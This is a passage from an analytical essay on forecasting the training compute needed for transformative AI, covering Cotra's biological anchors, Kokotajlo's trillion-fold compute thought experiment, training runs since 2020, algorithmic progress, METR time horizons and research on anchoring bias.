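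Another of his examples bears more directly on upper bounds. In 2006 Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films. The winning submission in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. The team didn't train one much larger model instead because there was no standard way at the time to get much better results by using much more compute. A trillion times more compute might have done little for those researchers, at least at first.

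### The exchange about soft upper bounds

These arguments count against a prediction more than against a bound, and Yudkowsky addresses this late in the dialogue. The Open Philanthropy character asks, "Doesn't our calculation at least provide a soft upper bound" on the computation that human-level intelligence requires? The character also asks how a calculation that can bound a quantity could be uninformative about it.

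Yudkowsky's character replies, "You assume that the architecture you're describing can, in fact, work at all". He considers this assumption "not only tentative but probably false", because he expects GPT-3's design to stall early. He also expects Cotra's inputs to be wildly inapplicable to whatever method produces the first AGI, which might include important parts that aren't neural networks.

The Open Philanthropy character then points out a tension with Yudkowsky's claim, elsewhere in the dialogue, that these estimates are predictably too high because knowledge accumulates and people look for the method that needs the least compute. If the method in Cotra's calculation would work with the stated amount of compute, her figure is an upper bound. If it might not work, or might need far more compute, Yudkowsky can't use the calculation to show that her dates are too late.

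Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that." He argues that biological estimates, taken on their own terms, would be very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Separately, he believes that Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own model of AI progress.

Karnofsky replied that he would call a slightly modified version of the disputed assumption "tentative and probably true". He answered the objection about dissimilarity by pointing out that two processes can be very different even though one needs no more compute than the other, and he thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

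Karnofsky would take a forecast based on the human brain's 20 watts seriously if the evidence for it were like the evidence he sees for compute. AI systems would have to improve steadily as they used more power and show insect-like abilities at roughly the power of an insect's brain, and there would have to be no better measure available. He thinks power has no such record.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument about dissimilarity, because an upper bound only has to be at least as high as the true requirement. But his argument assumes that researchers have a method that keeps producing better results with more compute, and the Netflix Prize shows that a whole field can lack one. Cotra's bound is therefore more plausible for the methods of 2020 than a similar bound would have been for those of 2007, even though the biology is the same.

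### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, then researching AI timelines, asks directly about the methods of 2020 in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagines that all computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with enough memory and bandwidth to match, and that researchers have about five years to get used to them. A training run like GPT-3's, which used about 3e23 FLOP, could then use about 3e35 FLOP, which he rounds to 1e35. He asks how likely it is that somebody would build TAI by the end of 2020.

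This amounts to asking how likely 1e35 FLOP is to be enough with 2020 algorithms. To make the amount easier to picture, he describes five projects that researchers might try. One of them, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar with a network about as large as a human brain, or ten million times the size of the original. He estimates that training it to match AlphaStar at StarCraft would take at most 1e30 FLOP. Its developers could then train it on all 30,000 games in a large online shop, with as much practice at each game as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. This would use about a tenth of the 1e35 FLOP, and with the rest OmegaStar could learn to predict text, images and video, and practise talking to billions of people.

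Another project starts with GPT-7, an imaginary language model with 1e17 parameters that learns from 1e17 pieces of text, audio and video. People then write a library of small programs that call the model, for example to break a vague question into parts or check a claim against a web search. They combine many such calls into something like a bureaucracy that can pursue a goal for a long time. Developers run 50,000 different bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keep and vary the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

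Kokotajlo's other projects are a more efficient re-run of evolution, a huge expansion of engineering simulations, and a search for a simulated brain that learns. His own reasoning gave a 99 per cent probability of TAI, which he lowered to 90 per cent out of caution and then to 80 per cent after hearing other people's doubts. The relation between compute and performance might break down, very long training examples might be necessary after all, or something unexpected might go wrong.

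### Big budgets and missing results

A reviewer of the post liked the question but found the examples much less convincing, because they describe the inputs to each project and leave readers to imagine the results. The numbers in the GPT-7 project sound impressive, but the reviewer calculated that GPT-3's training budget would have been enough for a smaller version with about 1,600 generations. Nobody knew what 1,600 generations would achieve, so it's hard to say what anyone would gain from 50,000.

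The number of generations is also doubtful. Kokotajlo's total holds only if each call processes about one token. If a call needs 1,000 tokens, which is reasonable for a task like checking a web page, the same budget allows about 50 generations instead of 50,000. Without knowing how results depend on the number of generations, we can't tell whether 50 would be too few for the project to succeed.

Data is another problem, because the magic in the story doesn't provide any. Under the later Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 3e35 FLOP would be to train a model with about 5e16 parameters on about 1e18 tokens, roughly 700,000 times as much data as Chinchilla had. Video would help, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

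Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that does involve a result. For the brain project, Kokotajlo assumes that simulating a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 generations of 100 simulated *C. elegans* worms, each living for one day, would take

302 neurons × 1.2e6 FLOP/s × 8.64e4 seconds × 10,000 worms ≈ 3e17 FLOP,

or about $3 worth of compute. If the method worked, Shah argued, somebody should already have a convincing worm. Kokotajlo replied that the project only needs a simulated brain that learns, not a faithful copy, and that each neuron in so small an animal may have its own specialised role. He still thought this project was the least likely of the five to succeed. The test counts against simulating brains, but has little bearing on OmegaStar or GPT-7, which extend methods that already worked.

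The thought experiment is useful mainly because it makes people state and defend a probability. The projects are weak evidence for any particular probability. Someone who says 50 per cent can reasonably ask for a result that would change their mind.

### What 12 OOMs can tell us about six

Developers will not have 1e35 FLOP any time soon, so a bound at that level may seem irrelevant to the near future. Kokotajlo argues that it matters anyway, because someone who becomes more confident that 12 extra OOMs are enough should usually become more confident that fewer are enough too. The relation is

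P(6 are enough) = P(12 are enough) × P(6 are enough, given that 12 are).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 per cent chance that 12 OOMs are enough and spreads it evenly over the twelve, so that the first six get 25 per cent. Because of the thought experiment, she raises the 50 per cent to 80. The chance she now gives the first six depends on where she puts the extra 30 points.

| Extra compute needed | Before | After, spread evenly | After, all extra above six |
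|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 OOMs | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 6 to 12 OOMs | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| More than 12 OOMs | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Spreading the extra probability evenly makes sense if she has learned only that very high requirements are less likely than she thought. But her original 25 per cent may have rested entirely on the possibility that predicting text teaches a model nearly everything it needs. If she concludes from OmegaStar that training on games would also work, given much more compute, but becomes no more confident about text, the 25 per cent should stay the same.

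Kokotajlo answers that the right-hand column implies a suspiciously sharp drop. It gives each OOM between six and twelve a probability of about 9 per cent. If the remaining 20 per cent covers the next six OOMs, each gets only about 3 per cent. She would then have to believe that the twelfth OOM is nearly three times as likely to be decisive as the thirteenth, although nothing in his projects depends on having exactly twelve. This is a good reason not to put all the extra probability just below twelve, but it doesn't require her to spread it evenly, so a figure between 25 and 40 per cent seems most reasonable.

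Carlsmith tried the exercise himself for AI that can plan and act strategically in the real world, which isn't quite the same as TAI. He gave a 35 per cent chance that enlarging and adjusting models like GPT-3 would be enough at 1e35 FLOP. If that failed, he gave OmegaStar's kind of training a 40 per cent chance, which adds 26 percentage points. Everything else added about 4 points, for a total of 65 per cent.

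His figure for 1e29 FLOP, or six extra OOMs, was 25 per cent. Spreading his 65 per cent evenly would have given about 32 per cent, so he puts somewhat more of his probability in the upper half of the range. He stressed that he was making the numbers up as he went. He also worried that a trillion is just a very impressive number, and suggested asking how the same exercise would have gone in earlier decades.

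Fairly small disagreements about the probability at 12 OOMs can move a forecast by years. Kokotajlo reads Cotra's median as about 1e35 FLOP. If someone raises the probability at that level from 50 to 80 per cent and scales up everything below it in proportion, the old 30 per cent point rises to 48 per cent (30 × 80/50), which is nearly the new median. Cotra's 2020 forecast put that point shortly after 2040 and her median shortly after 2050, so the change brings the median forward by about ten years.

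### Whether 1e43 differs from 1e60

The same reasoning should apply to much higher bounds, but a critic of Karnofsky's reply doubted that it does. The critic thought that nothing important in the argument would change if Cotra had estimated that re-running evolution would take 1e60 FLOP, instead of the 1e43 in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The critic concluded that the number contributed nothing to the argument.

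For someone who knows nothing else, the upper bound affects the near-term probability of having enough compute. If the requirement could be anywhere between 1e23 and 1e43 FLOP, with equal probability for each OOM, there is a 30 per cent chance that the first six of those 20 OOMs will be enough. Raising the upper bound to 1e60 increases the range to 37 OOMs and lowers that chance to 16 per cent.

Almost nobody is in that position, though. If we moved Cotra's evolution anchor from 1e41 to 1e60 and kept its weight at 10 per cent, her median would not change, because it depends on the five lower anchors. But the level that covers 90 per cent of her probability would rise enormously. The evolution figure therefore matters a lot for setting a very safe bound but very little for estimating the next few OOMs.

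The critic also argued that we can't infer how much compute a cleverer method needs from how much a brute-force one needs. This is sometimes true. A bicycle lock with eight dials has 10,000 times as many combinations as one with four, but cutting the chain takes just as long. But programmers often begin with a slow method that works and improve it step by step, and then the compute needed at the start does matter. An even spread over the OOMs treats AI as closer to the programmers' case. If the route to TAI has nothing in common with evolution, changing 1e43 to 1e60 should not affect our estimate of the compute that route needs.

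### Turning FLOP into dates

Karnofsky's dates also depend on an estimate of how much compute people will be able to buy. The blogger nostalgebraist objects that Cotra's dates depend on continued progress in hardware, and this is easy to check in Roger's version.

Roger assumes that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that the most anyone will eventually spend on a training run is either $1 billion or $100 billion. He treats the higher limit as about a thousandth of the world economy, so it rises as the economy grows. FLOP per dollar improves by about 32 per cent a year, and he considers several ways this improvement might slow. The figures below use his inputs and assume that the yearly improvement shrinks exponentially from 2020.

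| Progress in hardware | FLOP at the $100 billion limit in 2100 | FLOP at the $1 billion limit in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the current rate | 3e38 | 3e36 |
| Fades to 5% of that rate by 2200 | 2e34 | 2e32 |
| Fades to 5% of that rate by 2050 | 2e30 | 2e28 |
| Fades to 5% of that rate by 2030, with no economic growth | 3e28 | 3e26 |

The best and worst cases differ by about ten orders of magnitude. If the current rate continues, developers at the higher limit could afford 1e35 FLOP by about 2074. If it fades by 2050, they couldn't afford even 1e31 FLOP, the bottom of Roger's range for the shortest evolutionary history, by the end of the century. A bound of 1e35 FLOP would be equally valid in both cases, but in the worse one it wouldn't usefully bound the date.

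The objection is especially serious for Karnofsky's claim about 2100. Even if hardware keeps improving at the current rate, $100 billion would buy only about 1/300 of 1e41 FLOP. If progress fades by 2200, a case that roughly matches the most improvement Cotra expected this century, the shortfall grows to nearly seven OOMs. Larger budgets could close part of that gap, but better algorithms would have to close the rest.

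Nearer dates depend less on hardware than on how quickly investors become willing to spend. At the current rate, hardware progress adds only about two OOMs between 2020 and 2036. The largest run in 2020 cost about $10 million. Increasing that budget to $100 billion would add four OOMs, and companies could do that much faster than anyone could make chips 10,000 times cheaper.

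## What training runs since 2020 have shown

Developers have greatly increased the compute they use for training since 2020, and their largest runs have now reached some of the lower estimates of how much transformative AI needs. When a model trained with 1e26 FLOP isn't transformative, this is evidence that transformative AI needs more than 1e26 FLOP with that year's algorithms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a run can fall short for reasons other than compute.

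### The largest runs

| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3e23 |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 2.5e24 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2e25 |
| 2025 | Grok-3 (xAI) | over 1e26 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5e26 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | nearly 1e27 |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and in September 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) gives a newer, second-hand figure for Astra. It cites the New York Times, which put Astra at nearly an octillion operations and OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, at 18 quintillion.

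The leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to work it out from chips, electricity and time. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* covers two 2026 models, Claude Mythos from the company Anthropic and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes that a developer has 300 megawatts of power for training, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At low numerical precision these chips can perform about 4e20 FLOP/s. If they average 40 per cent of that speed for three months, the total is

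4e20 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2e28 FLOP for 2028. Such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that matters little when estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

The newest model doesn't always take the most compute to train. Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

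### How much a failed run rules out

Let p be the probability, before a run, that its compute is enough for TAI. Let q be the probability that a run with enough compute would fail anyway, for example because the data were poor. If the run fails, the probability that its compute was enough becomes

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Someone who starts at a probability of 30 per cent should drop to zero if they think that enough compute always succeeds (q = 0), but only to about 18 per cent if they think it fails half the time (q = 0.5).

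A failed run also weakens upper bounds, though not by much if they are high. When q is zero, the probability that a bound B is too low, after a run with compute C has failed, is

P(R > B) / P(R > C).

The invented forecaster from the beginning gave a 10 per cent chance that 1e26 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI and a 10 per cent chance that 1e37 would not be. If a run with 1e26 FLOP fails to produce it, her probability that 1e37 isn't enough rises from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent (10/90). Her probability that 1e30 is enough changes more, falling from 35 per cent to 28 per cent.

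### The cuts that Cotra and Epoch AI made

Cotra reduced the probability of requirements below 1e27 FLOP in all six anchors. The reduction shrank evenly with each order of magnitude from 1e23 to 1e27, so a requirement of 1e25 kept about half its original probability. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10 per cent of its probability, and every other anchor except the lifetime one lost less than 5 per cent.

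Most of this range is above the compute of any run tried by 2020, so the cut depends on her assumption that companies would already have paid for a transformative run. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion. The assumption looks weaker now, because companies can evidently overlook a profitable run for years. GPT-4 used about 200 times AlphaStar's compute and was a commercial success, but no company had paid for a run of that size by 2020.

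Epoch AI made a similar correction in 2023, when the largest runs used about 1e25 FLOP. It modelled TAI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as runs get larger. If the largest run has compute C and the requirement is T, the expected number of arrivals per year is (C/T)^0.3. Even when the largest run matches the requirement, there is therefore a 37 per cent chance that TAI does not arrive that year. Epoch AI then updated on eight years without TAI at 1e17 FLOP, two at 1e23 and one at 1e25.

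The table shows how much of its original weight each requirement keeps, before the weights are rescaled to total 100 per cent. The last column adds a year of runs like Grok 4, which come to about 5e27 FLOP in 2023 terms if algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI, 2023 | Epoch AI's formula with one more year at 5e27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
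| 1e25 | 50% | 22% | 0.03% |
| 1e27 | 100% | 68% | 13% |
| 1e30 | 100% | 95% | 78% |
| 1e33 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Epoch AI's formula is more cautious than a sharp cutoff because it allows for the time people need to make good use of new compute. However, no evidence supports the exponent of 0.3, which Epoch AI chose to smooth the result. With this exponent, a run of 5e27 FLOP counts noticeably against a requirement 200 times larger.

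### How fast algorithms have improved

To compare Grok 4 with Cotra's anchors, we have to convert its compute into 2020 terms, and the result depends on how fast algorithms have improved.

Cotra relied mainly on the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown retrained, which imply that efficiency improved about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress, about 1.3 times a year, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for TAI. Most later estimates are higher. Using data from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about four by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

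Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also estimate a gain in efficiency of about threefold. They measured how quickly the price of running models at a given level of performance fell, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. They used models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep those prices close to the cost of running the models. But their estimate is for the efficiency of running a model, while Ho and colleagues measured the efficiency of training one. The two could easily have improved at different rates, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate.

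Other methods give very different results. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses records set in a competition for training a small language model quickly, and finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, reports a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate comes from a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and it includes improvements made after pretraining.

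The MIRI figure concerns how little compute a developer needs to match a model someone else has already built. That developer can copy methods and learn from the existing model's output, but neither helps much in building a model more capable than any that exists. The figure is therefore probably too high for converting the largest runs into 2020 terms.

A single multiplier may be the wrong way to measure how much training methods have improved since 2020. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* attributes much of DeepSeek's efficiency to innovations that work best at large scale. If most gains are like this, tests on small models understate them, and 2020 methods fall further behind as training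 runs get larger.

### Which estimates the runs have overtaken

Grok 4 came about five years after GPT-3. At the usual rate of threefold a year, its effective compute in 2020 terms is

5e26 × 3^5 ≈ 1e29 FLOP.

Including improvements after pretraining could raise the rate, so the table also shows a rate of six. Astra gets one more year of progress.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
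|---|---|---|
| None | 5e26 | 1e27 |
| 1.6 times | 5e27 | 2e28 |
| 3 times | 1e29 | 7e29 |
| 6 times | 4e30 | 5e31 |

PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP in 2022, without any allowance for better algorithms. If algorithmic progress is threefold or faster, training runs have also passed Cotra's adjusted median for that anchor, 1e28. Astra falls short of the short-horizon median of 1e31 at a threefold rate but exceeds it at a sixfold rate. No run comes near the genome anchor's 3e33 or the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34 at any rate in the table.

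The Direct Approach conversion has to start from 2023, the base year Epoch AI uses. Astra is then equivalent to about 3e28 FLOP at the threefold rate and 2e29 at the sixfold rate. The higher figure equals the requirement for a typical scientific paper under the corrected scaling law, so this estimate may be close to its first real test.

A lifetime's computation was too low as an upper bound for the methods of the day, by at least three orders of magnitude. Astra used about 1,000 times as much raw compute as Carlsmith's central estimate for a person growing up, and probably some 700,000 times as much in 2020 terms, yet world economic growth is still nowhere near 20 per cent a year.

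These runs can't show why the figure fell short. The brain may do much more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate. At 1e21 FLOP/s, a rate he gives at most a 10 per cent chance of being too low, a lifetime takes 1e30 FLOP, and developers are still a factor of 1,000 short of that in raw compute. Alternatively, current models may lack the newborn's inherited design. This seems more likely, because they are trained on far more text than any person reads and still make mistakes that people don't.

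The effect on Cotra's full distribution is small. If the runs so far rule out her entire lifetime anchor (5 per cent of her probability) and the lower half of her short-horizon anchor (10 per cent), they remove 15 per cent in total. The chance that 1e41 FLOP isn't enough then rises from about 15 per cent to about 18. With each remaining anchor reduced to its median, as before, the overall median is still at the medium-horizon anchor.

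Later runs could test more of the range. In his 2025 post *Takeoff speeds update*, the forecaster John Crox expects energy to become a serious obstacle at about 1e29 raw FLOP, data at 1e30, and communication between chips at 1e31. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach 1e29 FLOP around 2029. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year for the nine years from 2020, such a run would be equivalent to 2e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to the genome anchor.

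### Other reasons for a run to fall short

Grok 4's performance suggests that q is well above zero. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found. If so, 5e26 × 3^5 overstates its effective compute, because the formula assumes that Grok 4 used the best methods of 2025.

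A shortage of data may increasingly limit training runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest model of 2028 will have 4.5 times less data than a model of its size needs. If such a run disappointed, the result would be little evidence about whether the same compute would have worked with enough data.

The definition of TAI causes a different difficulty, because a model may be capable of transforming the economy years before it does so. Firms need time to reorganise their work and build enough computers to run it. If this takes three years, the newest run whose effects could have fully appeared by 2026 would be GPT-4, which is equivalent to only about 5e26 FLOP in 2020 terms at threefold progress a year, or 4e27 at sixfold. Growth figures alone would then justify a cut roughly where Cotra's taper ended in 2020.

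Researchers can also examine the models directly, without waiting for the economy to respond. Cotra's virtual human has to do a remote worker's job about as well as a person. In early 2026 she judged that AI systems were still worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, which is good evidence that the models of that time weren't virtual humans. A less capable system might still turn out to be transformative once it is in use everywhere.

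### Two retrospectives on the forecasts

In 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked why Cotra's dates now look about 20 years too late. He splits the observed 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute into a factor of 3.6 from raw compute and a factor of 3.0 from algorithms. Raw compute alone grew as fast as Cotra had expected from both combined. But algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in her growth forecast on a log scale, because she had assumed they would contribute a factor of only 1.3 a year.

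Part of the rest comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra left out. Epoch AI finds that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This can't continue for long, since a company that trains one model for years will fall behind competitors who start later with better chips and methods.

Alexander's numbers draw on Crox's assessment of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's work to include AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson's report, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get effective compute. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) compares growth of about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data with about 2.5-fold in the original version of Davidson's model. His figures differ from Alexander's because he compares the data with a different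 forecast and takes raw compute to be growing four- to fivefold.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement, which changed the date more than faster growth did. In Davidson's model, faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for slower future growth and other scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030.

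His argument for the lower requirement starts from existing models. He assumes that the systems of late 2024, trained with about 1e27 effective FLOP in 2022 terms, could automate 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together these imply a requirement of about 2e32 FLOP, instead of Davidson's 1e36. In 2020 terms this is about 2e33, a little below Cotra's median.

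Partial successes may be more useful than failures for setting an upper bound, because a failure can only show that the requirement is higher. But Crox's inputs are uncertain. His evidence for the 2.5 per cent includes a METR test in which late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers given four hours, and he admits that the share is hard to establish. The six orders of magnitude are Davidson's judgement, based partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. When Crox assumes 1 per cent and eight orders of magnitude instead, the requirement rises to 1e35.

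Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors "match nicely" with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression, and nobody can test the anchors themselves yet. Both retrospectives mainly show that she was wrong about how soon compute would become available. If effective compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP, it would be about 7e26 FLOP in 2026. At 10.7-fold a year, it is about 5e29 FLOP, some 700 times more. The faster growth alone is a reason to expect TAI sooner, but the absence of TAI at 5e29 FLOP is also weak evidence that TAI requires more compute than expected.

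### What METR's time horizons imply

METR measures a model's time horizon as how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who now works at METR, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 test tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

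This suggests that a model can do long tasks without learning from training examples that are just as long. For a model with a trillion parameters (an illustrative size, since developers keep the real ones secret), Cotra's formula, with the same constants as before, gives about 7 trillion training examples. If each lasted 12 hours, the model would need 9 billion years of experience and about 9e30 FLOP, some 9,000 times the raw compute of the largest run. Models that can do long tasks must therefore have an effective horizon length far shorter than those tasks, or learn from far fewer examples than the formula predicts. Either would lower Cotra's medium and long anchors.

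Time horizons also give a rough estimate of the compute needed. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. A month of work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025, this would take about 27 months, during which effective compute would grow about 200-fold at Alexander's rate. If Opus 4.6's effective compute was about 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, like Grok 4's, a one-month horizon would need about 2e31 FLOP and a one-year horizon about 3e33.

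If horizons double twice as fast per unit of effective compute, the figures fall to 1e30 and 2e31. All of these are well below the long-horizon anchor's 1e38.

The long-horizon anchor is hard to reconcile with that trend, but the evidence for the trend is weak. METR's set has few very long tasks, and METR has only guessed how long a person would need for many of them. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. All the tasks are in software, and the result depends heavily on which kind of software task one chooses. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Scientific research and management offer much less feedback of that kind, so models may still need long training examples to learn them.

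Horizons also don't show how much compute contributed relative to other factors. METR (2026) points out that capability trends lag behind their causes, and that attributing progress to AI's own research requires separate estimates of human research and training compute. The same problem arises when estimating a FLOP requirement from the trend.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, but nobody knows what score would correspond to TAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index also isn't an independent check on the horizons, because its inputs include METR's results.

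### Cotra's own revisions

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for TAI from the early 2050s to about 2040. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Cotra also began to doubt that very long horizons are a separate obstacle. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split usefully between people, but a project that takes many months usually consists of smaller tasks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might plan a project and assign the parts to others. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, transformative AI doesn't need year-long training examples,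 which weakens the case for the long-horizon anchor.

In the same post she gives a 10 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated, with no human involvement, by the end of 2026. She thinks this is much more likely in the following three to five years. Full automation of AI research isn't the same as TAI, but it would probably lead to TAI fairly quickly, so her estimate implies a real possibility that TAI requires only slightly more compute than the largest runs already use.

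## How starting points shape the estimates

Most of the estimates so far started from some other number. Cotra multiplies the brain's computation by ten and a lifetime's by a thousand, and uses evolution's unadjusted. This is a respectable method, similar to how a surveyor may value a house by starting from the sale price of the one next door, then adding for an extra bedroom and subtracting for damp. It works if the starting figure is relevant and the corrections are about the right size.

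An anchor in this sense is a deliberate choice. The anchoring effect is an involuntary tendency to keep one's judgement too close to the number it started from, even when one knows that the number is irrelevant. The method doesn't have to produce this effect, but it creates many opportunities for it, especially when nobody can measure how large a correction should be.

### What the experiments found

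In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

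One way to measure the effect is to divide the difference between the answers by the difference between the starting numbers. Here that gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 36 per cent. People who ignored the wheel would score zero, and people who repeated its number would score 100 per cent.

The anchoring effect has held up much better than many famous results in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and all four effects were larger than in the original study. Their starting numbers were true bounds. For example, they told some people that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, and the second group gave much higher estimates. This is closer to the position of an AI forecaster, who may know that the compute requirement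 is above one figure and probably below another.

Expertise gives only limited protection against the influence of a starting point. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) let estate agents inspect a house and told them its asking price. The agents valued the house at $67,811 on average when the asking price was $65,900, and at $75,190 when it was $83,900. Their valuations rose by 41 per cent of the increase in asking price, compared with 48 per cent for students with no experience of selling houses. In a smaller study, *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. They gave about five months after rolling a 3 and about eight after rolling a 9.

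Cotra's starting points differ from a dice roll because she thought of them herself and knew they needed correcting. Similarly, someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water and adjust downwards, because they know vodka freezes at a lower temperature. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied this kind of adjustment by asking people for an estimate and the range of values they considered plausible. The estimates tended to fall in the part of the range nearer the starting point. People seem to stop adjusting at the first value that looks plausible.

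None of these experiments shows that a particular FLOP estimate is biased. Cotra chose her anchors because she thought they were informative, so staying fairly close to them may be correct. She also built each distribution on the assumption that its anchor was the best one to use, so each estimate should stay near its anchor. Any bias would be in how far the estimate is adjusted from its anchor or in how much weight the anchor gets.

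### Cotra's adjustments

| Quantity | Starting figure | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's computation per second | 1e15 FLOP (the brain) | Up 1 OOM | 1e16 FLOP |
| Number of parameters | 1e16 (model's FLOP per second) | Down 1.5 OOMs | 3e14 |
| Lifetime anchor | 1e24 FLOP | Up 3 OOMs | 1e27 FLOP |
| Parameters in the genome anchor | 7.5e8 (bytes in the genome) | None | 7.5e8 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | None | 1e41 FLOP |
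| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 16 months | Nearly doubled | About 2.5 years |

The parameter count has the best support, because existing networks limit how far off it can be. Those networks imply a range whose midpoint on a log scale is 10 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30 because she expected researchers to raise the ratio to save data.

The three OOMs that she "somewhat arbitrarily" added to the lifetime anchor are more revealing, because two of her reasons suggest a range. The amount of experience existing models needed suggests adding two to four OOMs, and the comparison with natural technologies suggests three to five. These ranges overlap between three and four, and she chose the end nearer the starting figure. Epley and Gilovich would predict this choice, but one case doesn't prove that their explanation applies here.

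She left the genome figure unchanged "for simplicity". She also gave it about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, to match the uncertainty in her comparison between a transformative model and the brain. That comparison provides little evidence about how many parameters a genome-like design would need.

The last row is a reason not to blame every error on too little adjustment. The 16-month halving time comes from the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown retrained. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same study reported 13 months for software that solves a type of planning problem, measured over 21 years. Cotra also had a second-hand summary of progress in six other areas, with halving times between 13 and 36 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, partly because it might need advances in vision, language and movement at once.

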